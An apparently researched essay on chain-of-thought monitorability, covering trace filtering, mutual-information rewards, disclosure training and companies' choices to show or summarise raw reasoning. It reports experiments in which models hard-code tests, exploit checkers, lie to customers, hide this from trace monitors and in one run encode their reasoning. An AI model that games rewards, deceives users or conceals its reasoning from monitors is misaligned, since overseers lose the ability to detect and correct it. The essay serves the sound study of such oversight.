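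The pressure comes from the choice of training examples. Suppose a developer collects traces from an earlier model, and 100 of them come from attempts in which the model cheated without being caught. Half of those 100 mention the cheating. A readability filter keeps 40% of the traces that mention it, which tend to be hesitant, and 90% of those that don't. That leaves 20 that mention the cheating and 45 that don't, so the share that mention it falls from 50% to 31%. If the next model reproduces that share and the developer filters its traces the same way to train a third model, the share falls to 16%, and one more round brings it to 8%.

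These numbers are invented, and so is the assumption that each model faithfully copies its predecessor. But nobody in the example penalises cheating or candour, or even thinks about either.

Redwood Research is concerned about this kind of inheritance at OpenAI, which sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones. Later models may pick up traces that are already hard to monitor, and OpenAI's staff might struggle to find the original fault later. The reviewer thinks this could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading he was asked to assess. A reader replied that even traces from an undamaged model could do harm, because any polished example may teach a model that its reasoning should look nice. They also guessed that this doesn't matter much if the fine-tuning comes before RL. Neither offered a measurement, so all of this is conjecture.

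A 2026 experiment by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels provides better evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to hide its reasoning. They gave gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, the role of a customer-support agent whose company had a faulty product. They first fine-tuned it on documents describing a company policy of concealing defects and shutting down any agent that disclosed one. The agent began to lie to customers and discussed the lie openly in its traces. They then fine-tuned it on documents describing a monitor that checks traces for such discussion, again with a threat of shutdown. The agent stopped acknowledging the defect in its traces, even though none of the documents contained an example of hidden reasoning and there was no RL.

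*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this. The original model disclosed the defect 99.3% of the time. The fine-tuned model denied it 75.7% of the time, and the accuracy of a monitor reading only the traces fell from 97.8% to 72.8%.

So text alone can teach a model to keep something out of its trace. This differs from inheritance, though, because the documents described a monitor and a threat, which a filtered set of maths solutions doesn't. Inheritance would be fairly easy to test directly. Researchers could take traces from a model that hides its cheating, keep only those that look clean and reach the right answer, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on them. If the copy cheats on new tasks, they could check whether its traces hide the cheating too. A second copy, fine-tuned on candid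 traces from the same tasks, would be the control.

Until someone runs that test, a developer can at least compare the traces it discards with those it keeps. If mentions of shortcuts, guesses or doubts about the task appear much more often in the discarded traces, the filter is selecting against them as well as improving readability.

### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Training may also be able to make traces more informative. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (ICLR 2026) proposes a reward based on the conditional mutual information $I(O;Z \mid X)$, which measures how much the trace $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the output $O$ for someone who already knows the prompt $X$. The developer doesn't have to specify which outputs are bad, so the reward doesn't depend on a particular monitor that the model could learn to evade.

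To estimate it, Anwar and colleagues use the group of attempts that RL already produces for each prompt. For attempt $i$ in a group of $K$,

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)$$

The estimate compares the probability of the output after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces in the group. Suppose a group has four traces, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the estimate is $\log(0.8/0.3)$, or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the estimate would be 0. The researchers then divide by the length of the output so that long outputs have no advantage.

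The reward therefore depends on differences between attempts. If every attempt at a coding task cheats in exactly the same way, each trace predicts each output equally well, so a trace that describes the cheating gets no extra reward.

A monitor also doesn't need to predict the whole output. It needs to predict some property of it, $Y$, such as whether the program cheats. The total splits into two parts:

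$$I(O;Z \mid X) = I(Y;Z \mid X) + I(O;Z \mid X, Y)$$

Only $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ helps the monitor. A model could raise the total by announcing the variable names it is about to use, without mentioning cheating. *Learning to Be Monitored* makes the same criticism. Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge it, but argue that if training only adds information about the output to the trace, monitoring can't get worse for any property. They concede that training may not meet this condition.

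They tested the reward on small models, mostly with 7 billion parameters, in three settings with built-in loopholes. In a coding task, the model saw two tests and could pass them by hard-coding the answers, while a hidden third test checked whether the program worked. In a set of hard maths problems, the checker accepted any negative number. In a task translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, the reward required only that the result compile, so a meaningless statement could pass.

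In the maths and Lean tasks, the traces became misleading even when the reward depended only on the output. The model wrote what looked like real working, then submitted an answer that used the loophole. Adding a reward for satisfying a monitor made the traces more misleading. On the coding task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

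With the mutual information reward added to the monitor reward, the model unlearned cheating on the coding task and never started cheating on the maths problems. It still cheated on Lean, but much less. On one maths problem about melting snowballs, the model trained without the new reward reached 1/2 in its trace but answered −50, while the model trained with it reached 1/2 and gave that as its answer. The correct answer was 1/5, so the model was still wrong, but a reader of the trace could have predicted its answer.

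The traces also became more complete. A language-model judge rated their coverage from 0 to 4, using the method of Emmons and colleagues. On the coding task, coverage was 0.81 after training on the task reward alone, 1.67 with the monitor reward added, and 2.60 with the mutual information reward added too. On the maths problems, adding the mutual information reward raised coverage only from 3.27 to 3.33. The models that scored 3.27 were fooling their monitor, which suggests that a judge can rate a misleading trace as highly complete.

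### Repairing damaged traces

The extra training stage mentioned earlier, from the October 2026 follow-up *Monitorability Is Trainable*, uses this reward with some safeguards. Anwar and colleagues stop giving extra credit to the most informative quarter of traces, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also limit how far the model's output may change for a given prompt and trace. Without that limit, a model could raise its score by giving ordinary phrases meanings that only it understands. The limit discourages this because the same phrase would have to lead to a different output than before.

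The repair was tested on gpt-oss-120b after 200 steps of training with a length penalty. On science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as scored by a judge for coverage and legibility, while keeping 80% of the token savings. It transferred less well to competition maths, where it recovered 24% and kept 73% of the savings. After adjustment for length, the model showed no meaningful increase in its ability to control its trace on the science questions. This matters because more control would make the trace easier to falsify.

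A harder case was a small coding model that had learned to cheat and hide it from a monitor. The table also includes the share of attempts that fail even the two visible tests, which can be calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Cheats | Solves the task | Fails the visible tests | Monitor catches, of cheats | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86% | 11% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
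| Mutual information only | 11% | 21% | 69% | 55% | 20% |
| With the limit on outputs | 27% | 49% | 25% | 37% | 4% |

Mutual information alone gives the lowest rate of cheating and the highest rate of detection, but largely because it damages the model, which fails the visible tests in about two-thirds of its attempts. The version with the limit is more useful. It cuts undetected cheating from about 85 to about 17 of every 100 attempts and more than quadruples the share of tasks the model really solves, though the monitor still misses most of the remaining cheats.

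Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways a trace can become more informative. In what they call revelation, the model behaves as before but starts to write about that behaviour. In replacement, it switches to different behaviour that comes with a clearer trace. Their objective treats the two the same.

After 200 steps of repair, the customer-support agent disclosed the defect every time, and the monitor's accuracy rose to 100%. The training restored honesty in this setting, which is very good for customers. But with no lies left to detect, a monitor that never flagged anything would also have been 100% accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the traces would reveal a lie if the model told one.

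Anwar and colleagues got even more ambiguous results when they trained Qwen3-32B on prompts that contained signs of being a test. The share of traces that mentioned being tested rose from 12% to 28% with a strong limit on outputs, but fell to 7% with a weak one. In every version, the model carried out far fewer harmful requests, although refusing was not part of the reward. The researchers couldn't establish whether the model was revealing suspicions it already had or forming new ones, and each figure comes from a single training run.

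### Rewarding disclosure directly

Another approach is to train models to write about whatever influenced them. *Learning to Be Monitored* built pairs of prompts with and without an added influence, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive, and trained three models in three ways. In the first, a copy of the model received private guidance to explain the influence, and the model learned from the copy's traces. In the second, the guided copy scored the model's own traces word by word. The third method was reinforcement learning.

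Scores rose for all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor after training on a version of g-mean². The largest gain came from RL on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, whose score with one monitor rose from 46 to 76 out of 100.

The study also found a way to check whether such gains are real. OpenAI's adjusted sensitivity score for intervention tests is calculated as if as many of the monitor's successes as possible were on answers the influence caused. Calculating it as if as few as possible were gives a lower bound. In the earlier example, a monitor that flags 71% of the answers matching a hint gets the maximum score, but the lower bound is only 58%, so the monitor might be missing about two in five of the answers the hint caused. Of the 27 combinations, 26 also improved on the lower bound. On individual tasks, the two measures could move in opposite directions, and in one case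 the usual score rose by 12 points while the lower bound fell by 6.

The RL reward could teach a model to deceive and to write about it in its trace. A model gets 4 points if it does what the influence was pushing it to do and its trace gives the influence as the reason. It loses 2 if only one of these is true, and gets 0 if neither is. On tasks with an incentive to deceive, an honest answer therefore gets 0, while a deceptive answer whose trace gives the incentive as the reason gets 4. The monitorability scores wouldn't reveal this problem, because they measure detection. A developer copying the method should reward honest answers with candid traces at least as highly. The guided methods avoid the problem because their guidance also covers explaining why the model rejected an influence.

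In one marketing example, a prompt pressed Qwen3.5-9B to promote an app as private even though the app collected user data. Before training, the model rejected the deception in its trace but promoted the app as private anyway. After training, its answers were similar, but its traces connected them to the pressure for downloads, and the monitors caught every one. The training seems to have made the model reveal its reasons, although it may instead have taught the model to mention whatever the prompt adds.

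*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) objects to such methods because they typically need an extra model in the training loop as a judge or simulator. Its own method changes the structure of training instead of the reward, and the paper reports that this made models' use of shortcuts more visible in their traces.

### When the measure becomes the target

When a developer rewards a model for scoring well on a measure of monitorability, a high score becomes weaker evidence that the model's traces are informative. The model may only have learned to produce high scores.

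Something similar happened to mutual information. Anwar and colleagues found that as models learned to evade a monitor on the coding task, the mutual information estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.93. When mutual information was added to the reward, the correlation dropped to 0.35, and on the maths problems it dropped from 0.87 to 0.04. They see this as a good result because the traces stayed informative despite the pressure from the monitor. Part of the drop may also be statistical, because correlations tend to weaken when both quantities stay high and vary little. Either way, a developer who trains on the estimate can no longer use it to tell how well a monitor is working.

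The researchers also tested whether a model would game a reward it knew about. They trained gpt-oss-120b on science questions. In one version, the prompt explained that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the grader in only about 1% of traces, and the researchers concluded that current models don't seem to game the reward. However, the model found a harmless but useless way to score higher, which was to repeat the answer. The share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. The estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064, while coverage, the quality it is meant to measure, fell from 3.81 to 3.52.

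The most extreme case comes from an experiment that rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. With that reward alone, the model left steps out of its trace. Adding the mutual information reward led to different results across five runs. In one, the model wrote full, readable solutions and no longer fooled the monitor. Three ended in a compromise, such as a trace containing mistakes that the model ignored. In the last, the model began to encode its reasoning. This run had by far the highest mutual information, because the estimate uses the model's own ability to interpret its trace. The model also failed to solve the equations, so its encoding didn't work well, though a more capable model might develop one that does.

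Anwar and colleagues suggest computing the estimate with a different model, which couldn't interpret a code private to the model being trained. That should help, although the model being trained might then learn to tailor its writing to the other model.

*Learning to Be Monitored* has a milder version of the problem. Its evaluation used different questions and monitors from its training, which makes it a better test than many studies have. But both sets of questions had an influence planted in the prompt, so a learned habit of commenting on the prompt could still raise the scores. The paper warns that its higher scores don't establish that the traces are more faithful, and it didn't test models that were trying to conceal something.

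A developer who trains for monitorability should therefore reserve some tests before training and never use them in the reward or to choose between checkpoints. The reserved tests should differ in kind from the training tasks. If the training plants hints in prompts, for example, the reserved tests can use impossible coding tasks, where success proves that the model cheated. The developer can also alter the conclusion of a trace and check whether the answer changes to match, or use probes that read the model's activations. If the trained measure improves but results on the reserved tests don't, the model has probably learned to satisfy the measure without becoming more monitorable.

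## Showing raw traces to users

The product decision to let customers read raw traces doesn't change the weights of the model they are using, but it can change the traces of later models. Customers react to what they read, and developers train on those reactions.

### How raters pass on a dislike

A developer may show paid raters the trace above each answer when they compare two responses to the same prompt, but train the reward model on the answers alone. Korbak and colleagues warned that the raters' opinions of the traces can still influence the reward model.

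A user asks how to reset a router, and the model writes two equally good answers. One follows a neutral trace. The other follows a trace that contains "This person obviously hasn't read the manual." Raters prefer the answer with the neutral trace 70% of the time. Reward models commonly turn preferences into scores with the formula

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so a 70% preference corresponds to a difference in reward of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

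The reward model's input includes the answers but not the insults in the traces. If answers that follow rude traces look just like the others, the model's best prediction for every pair is that each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. It therefore learns no difference between them, and the raters' dislike of rude traces only adds noise to the labels.

Now suppose that 80% of the answers after rude traces are curt, compared with 20% after neutral ones, and that raters don't mind curtness in itself. In a pair with one trace of each kind, the chance that only the answer after the rude trace is curt is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance that only the other answer is curt is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When exactly one answer is curt, raters therefore prefer the other one with probability

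$$\frac{0.64 \times 0.7 + 0.04 \times 0.3}{0.64 + 0.04} \approx 0.68$$

The reward model learns to score curt answers about 0.74 lower. During RL, answers that follow rude traces are curt more often, by 60 percentage points, so they earn about 0.44 less on average (0.6 × 0.74). This gap is roughly half the size of the raters' original preference, and through feedback spillover it trains the model to produce fewer rude traces.

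The example assumes that every pair contains a rude trace. If only 2% do and the rest contain two neutral traces, most curt answers follow neutral traces, and the score difference for curtness shrinks to about 0.03. This route should therefore put more pressure on common habits, such as tone, than on rare admissions.

An exception occurs when an admission in the trace goes with a distinctive feature of the answer. If programs with hard-coded test results appear only after traces that mention the hard-coding, raters mark those programs down however rare they are, and the reward model learns the full 0.85. But in this case the raters have learned about a real fault from the trace, and the reward model learns to penalise the fault itself. This is the best argument for showing traces to raters, although a developer could get the same benefit by giving raters hidden tests to run.

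There is some evidence for both links in this chain. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues had people ask a chatbot for help with habits or difficult feelings. The chatbot's advice came from the same prompting in every condition, but some people first saw a short "thinking" message for five seconds. People found the chatbot warmer and more caring when the message was about emotional support, and more competent and trustworthy when it was about expertise. They described the chatbot without a message as unengaging. The messages were statements of good intentions, so a real trace, with its false starts, could have a different effect.

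*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted hints into three models' reasoning traces to steer them away from something their answers normally contained. That content appeared in over 99% of answers without the hints. With them, it appeared in fewer than 15% of the Qwen models' answers and in 26% to 44% of DeepSeek-R1's, depending on the hint. The content of a trace can therefore affect the answer, but a deliberate hint is a much stronger influence than a rude aside.

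### User feedback and complaints

A user who clicks "thumbs down" below a visible trace may be reacting to the trace, the answer or both. If the company trains a reward model on those clicks, they affect the reward in much the same way as paid raters' judgments do.

The pressure is more direct if the company fine-tunes on conversations that users liked and leaves the traces in. Suppose 20% of traces are blunt, and users approve of 40% of the responses with blunt traces and 60% of the others. Then 14% of the approved conversations have blunt traces. The next model is trained on those traces themselves, so the pressure doesn't depend on the traces having anything in common with the answers.

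Complaints can create even stronger pressure. A trace might include speculation that a user is an alcoholic, or that a private citizen committed a crime. If a screenshot circulates, the company may try to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity by penalising such text during training, the kind of penalty Baker and colleagues advised against. A grader told to penalise embarrassing traces would probably also penalise admissions such as "I'll make this figure up".

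### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek treated the visible trace as a selling point. DeepSeek (2024) advertised a "Transparent thought process in real-time" when it announced a preview of R1 that November. In its guide for programmers, DeepSeek says customers with access to the trace can "view, display, and distill it". Distilling the trace means training another model on it, which DeepSeek explicitly permits in its R1 release notice. A trace style that DeepSeek chose for its readers can therefore spread to other companies' models.

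DeepSeek also shaped the traces for those readers. Its preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, calls the motive for the example traces "primarily product-driven", because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. Annotators rewrote traces from R1-Zero in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more traces using theirs as a guide, and people checked the results. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns.

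For later examples outside maths and code, DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a natural tone and no technical formatting. It also asked that the thinking begin with the user's situation and needs, including unstated ones. The style rules shouldn't make a plan harder to spot in a trace. The rule about the user's needs is riskier for monitoring, because a model can learto open with a paragraph about those needs whether or not they affect its answer.

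DeepSeek warned that the first-person style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users", and that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering rather than human-like intelligence. Safety researchers who read the traces could also trust them too much.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic also showed raw traces but tried not to shape them. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives three reasons for showing them: users can check answers more easily, contradictions between a model's thinking and its answers have helped researchers identify deception, and the traces are interesting to read. Anthropic left the traces out of its usual character training, which gives Claude its personality, because it wanted the model to have "maximum leeway" to think whatever it needed to reach an answer.

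Showing raw traces made the product less appealing. Anthropic told users that the thinking might sound detached and contain wrong or half-baked ideas, and that some people would find this frustrating. That frustration could tempt a company to polish the next model's traces.

The announcement also warned that attackers might use visible traces to find better ways around the model's safeguards. Much more speculatively, it said that a model that learned during training that its thoughts would be displayed might think less predictably or hide some of them. The later customer-support experiment, in which documents about a monitor led a model to stop writing about a defect, makes this more plausible. But those documents also included a threat to shut the model down, and showing traces to customers involves no such threat. Anthropic called the visible trace a "research preview" and left itself free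 to change its approach.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes two policies that block some of the ways showing traces to users could affect training. Anthropic says it did not train the Claude 3 models on prompts or outputs that users submitted, which should keep users' reactions to traces out of the reward. It also hid harmful text when displaying traces, using a classifier that checks the trace as the model writes it and encrypts any part that seems dangerous. The user can't read the encrypted part, but the model can still use it. In one example, a trace contains complete code for stealing login cookies, and the version shown to the user stops just before the code.

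These policies don't rule out feedback spillover, as the card acknowledges.

### What people gain from seeing traces

According to the system card, visible traces should help people write better prompts. If a customer asks for "recent" sales and the trace shows that the model took this to mean the past ten years, the customer can see which word to change. People also seem to like traces. The Interconnects newsletter post *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* says it is clear that users enjoy seeing them and that this builds trust.

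It is less certain that raw traces help users catch more errors. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people eight difficult exam problems with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished high school, but most couldn't solve the problems themselves. Those who also saw the raw trace accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% for those who saw only the answer.

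The researchers concluded that traces persuade people without informing them, but their own figures are slightly more favorable to traces. The figures imply that people accepted about 55% of the wrong answers when they saw the trace and 53% when they didn't, so nearly all of the extra answers they accepted were right. Overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4%, but with 25 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

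Other studies give more reason for caution. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They still agreed with the AI 81.7% of the time when they saw extensive reasoning, compared with 77.3% when they saw none. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed. Interactive diagrams of a trace may help, since participants in *ReTrace* (2025) said the diagrams exposed inefficiencies and redundancies in the reasoning.

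Outsiders can also find misbehaviour that the developer missed, and raw traces let researchers study a model without the company's permission. Palod and colleagues used R1 because it provides traces that closed models don't. But readers can only find what the model writes down. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by planting clues to the answers in multiple-choice questions. When a clue changed the model's answer, the model acknowledged it in its trace 30% of the time on one set of questions and 19% on the other. For a clue hidden in grading code, the figure was zero on both sets.

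### Why there is no agreed recommendation

Users who can see traces may notice and report problems, but Korbak and colleagues worried that visibility would also push companies to train the trace to "look safe". They therefore made no recommendation on whether to show traces to users.

That position seems right on present evidence. No published study appears to have measured how showing traces to users, or to raters, affects monitorability. The argument has three steps: visible reasoning changes people's judgements, traces affect answers, and rewards on answers can change traces. Each step has some experimental support, but nobody seems to have tested all three together. The danger from complaints depends more on what companies do than on their models, because a company can avoid it by never training on complaints.

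A developer could test this causal chain by having two groups of raters compare the same pairs of answers, with only one group seeing the traces. It could then train a reward model on each group's preferences, giving both reward models only the answers, and use each to train a copy of the same model. The difference between the two copies' monitorability scores would measure the effect of showing raters the traces. The rater comparison is cheap and useful by itself. With 400 pairs of equally good answers, a shift in preferences from 50% to 55% would be about two standard errors.

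### Safeguards for developers who show traces

- Hide the trace from paid raters. If they need help judging an answer, give them sources, test results or a log of the model's actions.
- Keep user ratings out of training, as Anthropic said it did. A developer that wants to use them can hide the trace in a random share of conversations and train only on ratings from those. Comparing the two sets of ratings will also show how much the trace affects them.
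- Remove traces from any liked conversations used for fine-tuning. Adding a second button for rating the trace is less reliable, because a trace the user dislikes can still lower the rating of the answer.
- Filter harmful text only in the displayed copy, and keep the filter's verdicts out of training and the choice between checkpoints.
- Decide before launch that complaints about a trace's tone will lead to changes in the interface or a clearer warning, not to changes in training.
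- Check the reward model for inherited preferences. Collect answers that followed off-putting and neutral traces, have raters who can't see the traces match them for quality, and compare their scores. In the router example, this would reveal the gap of 0.44.
- Run monitorability tests on each new model, including tests for the kinds of statement that users complain about. If traces have deteriorated, the repair stage proposed by Anwar and colleagues may help, though they present it as an addition to protecting traces from direct pressure.

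## Summarised and hidden traces as a response

A developer can keep customers' reactions from influencing the trace by no longer showing it to them. The raw trace stays with the company, where monitors can read it, and a separate model called a summariser writes the version customers see. Rules about tone, clarity and harmful content then apply only to the summary.

The software for summarising or hiding a trace is simple. *What Is Reasoning* explains that in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, a special marker opens the reasoning, and a program sends the text after it to a separate stream. The developer can display, summarise or withhold that stream without changing the model.

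### Keeping scores for the summary away from the trace

Suppose a trace contains "This person sounds drunk", and a customer complains. If the company shows raw traces, it can accept such remarks or train the model not to write them. If it shows summaries, it can tell the summariser to leave out speculation about the user, which changes the summaries immediately without altering the traces.

This protects the trace only if no reward based on the summary reaches the model that writes the trace. Let the summariser have weights $\phi$ and write a summary $s$ of the trace $z$ with probability $\sigma_\phi(s \mid z)$, and let $Q(s)$ be a score for following the company's display rules. The two models should then have separate updates:

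$$R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q(s)\,\nabla_\phi \log \sigma_\phi(s \mid z)$$

If $Q(s)$ is included in the first update, the update makes traces more likely when their summaries score well. The reasoning model can then raise its reward by leaving out anything that would lower the score if the summariser repeated it. If an embarrassing remark in the summary lowers the score by 0.5 and the summariser repeats 30% of such remarks, a trace containing one loses 0.15 on average, even though no grader has read the trace.

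A developer is unlikely to add $Q(s)$ to the reasoning model's reward on purpose, but customers' ratings could have the same effect if customers react to the summary. Suppose an insulting remark lowers approval by 20 percentage points among the people who see it. If the product shows the raw trace, a trace containing the remark loses all 20 points. If a summariser repeats 30% of such remarks, the trace loses 6 points on average. If the summariser removes every insult, the trace loses nothing, but customers never learn about the insults.

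The more faithful a summary is, the more of customers' dislikes it passes back into training. As with raw traces, the simplest safeguard is to keep customers' ratings out of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists data from users who opted in among the models' training data. Whether this includes reactions to displayed reasoning depends on what the company takes from that data.

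If one model writes both the trace and the summary, training it to summarise tactfully can make its traces more tactful too. If the developer fine-tunes its next model on customer conversations in which summaries have replaced the traces, that model will learn to reason in the style of a summary.

Anthropic's current design avoids some of this pressure. According to its developer guide, *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the thinking never receives it. This resembles the split between a mind and a face, in which one model reasons and another writes the output. But here the reasoning model still writes the final answer, so penalties on the answer can still change the trace.

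### OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's trace

OpenAI began hiding reasoning traces and showing users summaries in September 2024, with its o1 models. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) argues that a hidden trace can be used to monitor a model, for example for signs that it is manipulating the user. For this to work, the model has to be free to express its thoughts "in unaltered form", so the company can't train it to make the trace comply with policies or please users. But OpenAI also didn't want users to see an unaligned trace. It cited user experience and competitive advantage as further factors, and acknowledged that hiding the trace has disadvantages.

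A company can monitor its traces without hiding them. It can publish them and refuse to train on the reactions, which is roughly what Anthropic tried with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The argument for hiding traces makes more sense as a precaution against the company's own future behaviour, because a promise to ignore complaints becomes harder to keep once a screenshot of an ugly trace is in the news.

OpenAI did shape o1's trace to some extent. The same announcement describes "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" by teaching the model safety rules and how to reason about them. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, 93.4% of o1-preview's responses were safe, compared with 71.4% of GPT-4o's. Teaching a model to consult rules is different from penalising a trace that breaks them, and a gain that large is worth having. Still, a model that has learned to discuss the rules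 may do so even when they don't influence its answer.

To make up for hiding the trace, OpenAI said it was teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. This helps users but could increase spillover. In the earlier answer-key example, the reward gap between candid and silent traces would grow from 0.3 to 0.375 if the final message mentioned the key after 95% of candid traces instead of 80%. The effect would be smaller if an admission of cheating didn't count as a useful idea.

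OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took it to mean stopping other companies from training on the reasoning OpenAI had paid to develop. Developers have reason to worry about this kind of training, known as distillation, because a smaller model can learn from a good trace how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, notes that OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to create R1.

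Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers who tested whether traces create false trust, gave VentureBeat a more cynical explanation, suggesting that OpenAI may have realised people would notice how incoherent the raw traces were. He said DeepSeek-R1 produces 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem.

A company with a commercial interest in preventing distillation would hide its traces even if it trained on them heavily, so outsiders can't treat hidden traces as evidence that the company protects them from pressure.

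### Google and Anthropic withdraw raw traces

DeepSeek's decision to show R1's traces briefly created pressure to show more reasoning. In February 2025, OpenAI let o3-mini users see more of the model's reasoning. *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025), a TechCrunch report, described the earlier summaries as sometimes erroneous. OpenAI still processed the new version to remove unsafe content and simplify complicated ideas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, showed raw traces.

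Google then replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces with summaries. VentureBeat reported that developers on Google's forum called this a "massive regression". Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and gave the consumer app a cleaner look, since very few people read the thoughts there. For developers, he presented summaries as a first step towards making reasoning available through the API, the interface their programs use to access the model, which had not offered it before. He agreed that some uses require raw traces and said Google could explore bringing them back in its developer tool.

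These reasons are about convenience and may be good ones, but a cosmetic change protects the trace only if the company also keeps reactions to the summary out of training.

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it began using a smaller model to summarise long traces. The change looked minor at first, as Anthropic estimated that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need summarising. Anthropic said customers who wanted raw traces for advanced prompt engineering could ask its sales team about a new Developer Mode. In October, it was still directing customers to the sales team in the "rare cases" where they needed the full text.

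Summarising 5% of traces probably hid more than 5% of the reasoning. If those traces average 10,000 tokens and the rest average 500, the summarised traces contain 51% of all the text. They would also tend to come from the hardest tasks, where a model most needs to write down its reasoning and a reader can learn the most from it.

By late 2026, customers saw much less of models' reasoning. The table shows what programmers receive through each company's API, based on Anthropic's guide, Google's *Gemini thinking* guide and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide.

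| Company | Shown by default | Available on request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nothing on newer models, a summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier ones | A summary, or only short progress updates |
| Google | The final output | A summary, although some steps have none |
| OpenAI | The final output | A summary, sometimes only after OpenAI has verified the customer's organisation |

No display setting in Anthropic's API returns the raw trace. Several of its newer models may also refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer.

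Between tool calls, some Claude models write a short progress update for the person watching, such as a sentence on the bug they found and the file they are about to edit. Customers see a summary of the update. Unlike the reasoning, these updates are written for a reader, so developers will want to improve them. But the same model writes both, so a developer that rewards pleasant updates should check whether the reward also changes the reasoning, as with any other reward on the output.

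### What customers and researchers lose

Willison objected to o1's hidden trace on the day it launched. He builds software on language models and disliked paying for tokens he couldn't see. He called it a big step backwards to run a complex prompt without learning how the model had evaluated it. When Google made its change, one user wrote on its forum that diagnosing problems had become impossible without the raw trace, and another said they had to guess why the model failed.

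A summary can be too general to help a developer debug a model. Suppose a travel-booking agent built on a reasoning model books a flight for 3 April when the customer wanted 4 March. The raw trace might show the model reading "3/4" as a British date, which the developer could fix with one line in the prompt. A summary that says "Checking flights for the requested date" would be accurate but would leave out the misreading.

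OpenAI's o3 has also sometimes returned no summary, particularly when the request included tools, according to a reply apparently from the company's staff in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Leaving tools out made summaries more reliable, but that is little help to developers debugging agents that depend on tools. The reply said that OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5 and planned to extend this to o3.

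Most people lose little when they can't see the raw trace. Kambhampati told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of the raw text, and he expects them to find summaries easier to understand. A fairly small group of developers and researchers loses more, but other people benefit from the faults they find.

Researchers outside the company can no longer test monitorability properly. If a monitor reads a summary and misses a cheat, they can't tell whether the model left the cheat out of its trace or the summariser removed it.

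Readers may find it hard even to tell whether a displayed trace is raw or summarised. In the discussion thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, someone asked why Claude's traces were much more readable than o3's. One participant guessed that Claude's were mostly raw, citing the 5% figure from the Claude 4 system card. Others pointed out that Anthropic's programming guide described the text as a summary, and that the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer said that most traces were shown in full. Anthropic now says that the displayed text is never the raw trace. Readers who don't know this can easily mistake the summariser's good prose for a property of the reasoning model.

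A participant in the same thread had noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw traces looked unusually structured and legible, but had never measured this and could no longer do so after Google's change.

Outsiders can still measure the length of hidden traces, because OpenAI and Google report how many tokens each one used. The trace accounts for 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens (86%) in a sample response in OpenAI's guide, and 297 of 468 (63%) in one in Google's. A researcher could run the same few hundred prompts on each new model and record the counts. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor in OpenAI's tests, so a sharp drop in length would be a good reason to ask the company for its monitorability results. The counts wouldn't show whether the remaining text had become misleading.

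When traces are summarised or hidden, the public has to rely on the company's own reading of them. To its credit, OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's decline, but readers of the system card can't check the examples it chose or look for problems it didn't consider.

### Whether a summary keeps what matters

In June 2025, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* stated that no tools existed to assess how faithful the companies' summaries were to the full traces. Such tools would need to compare the two texts, but customers get only the summaries.

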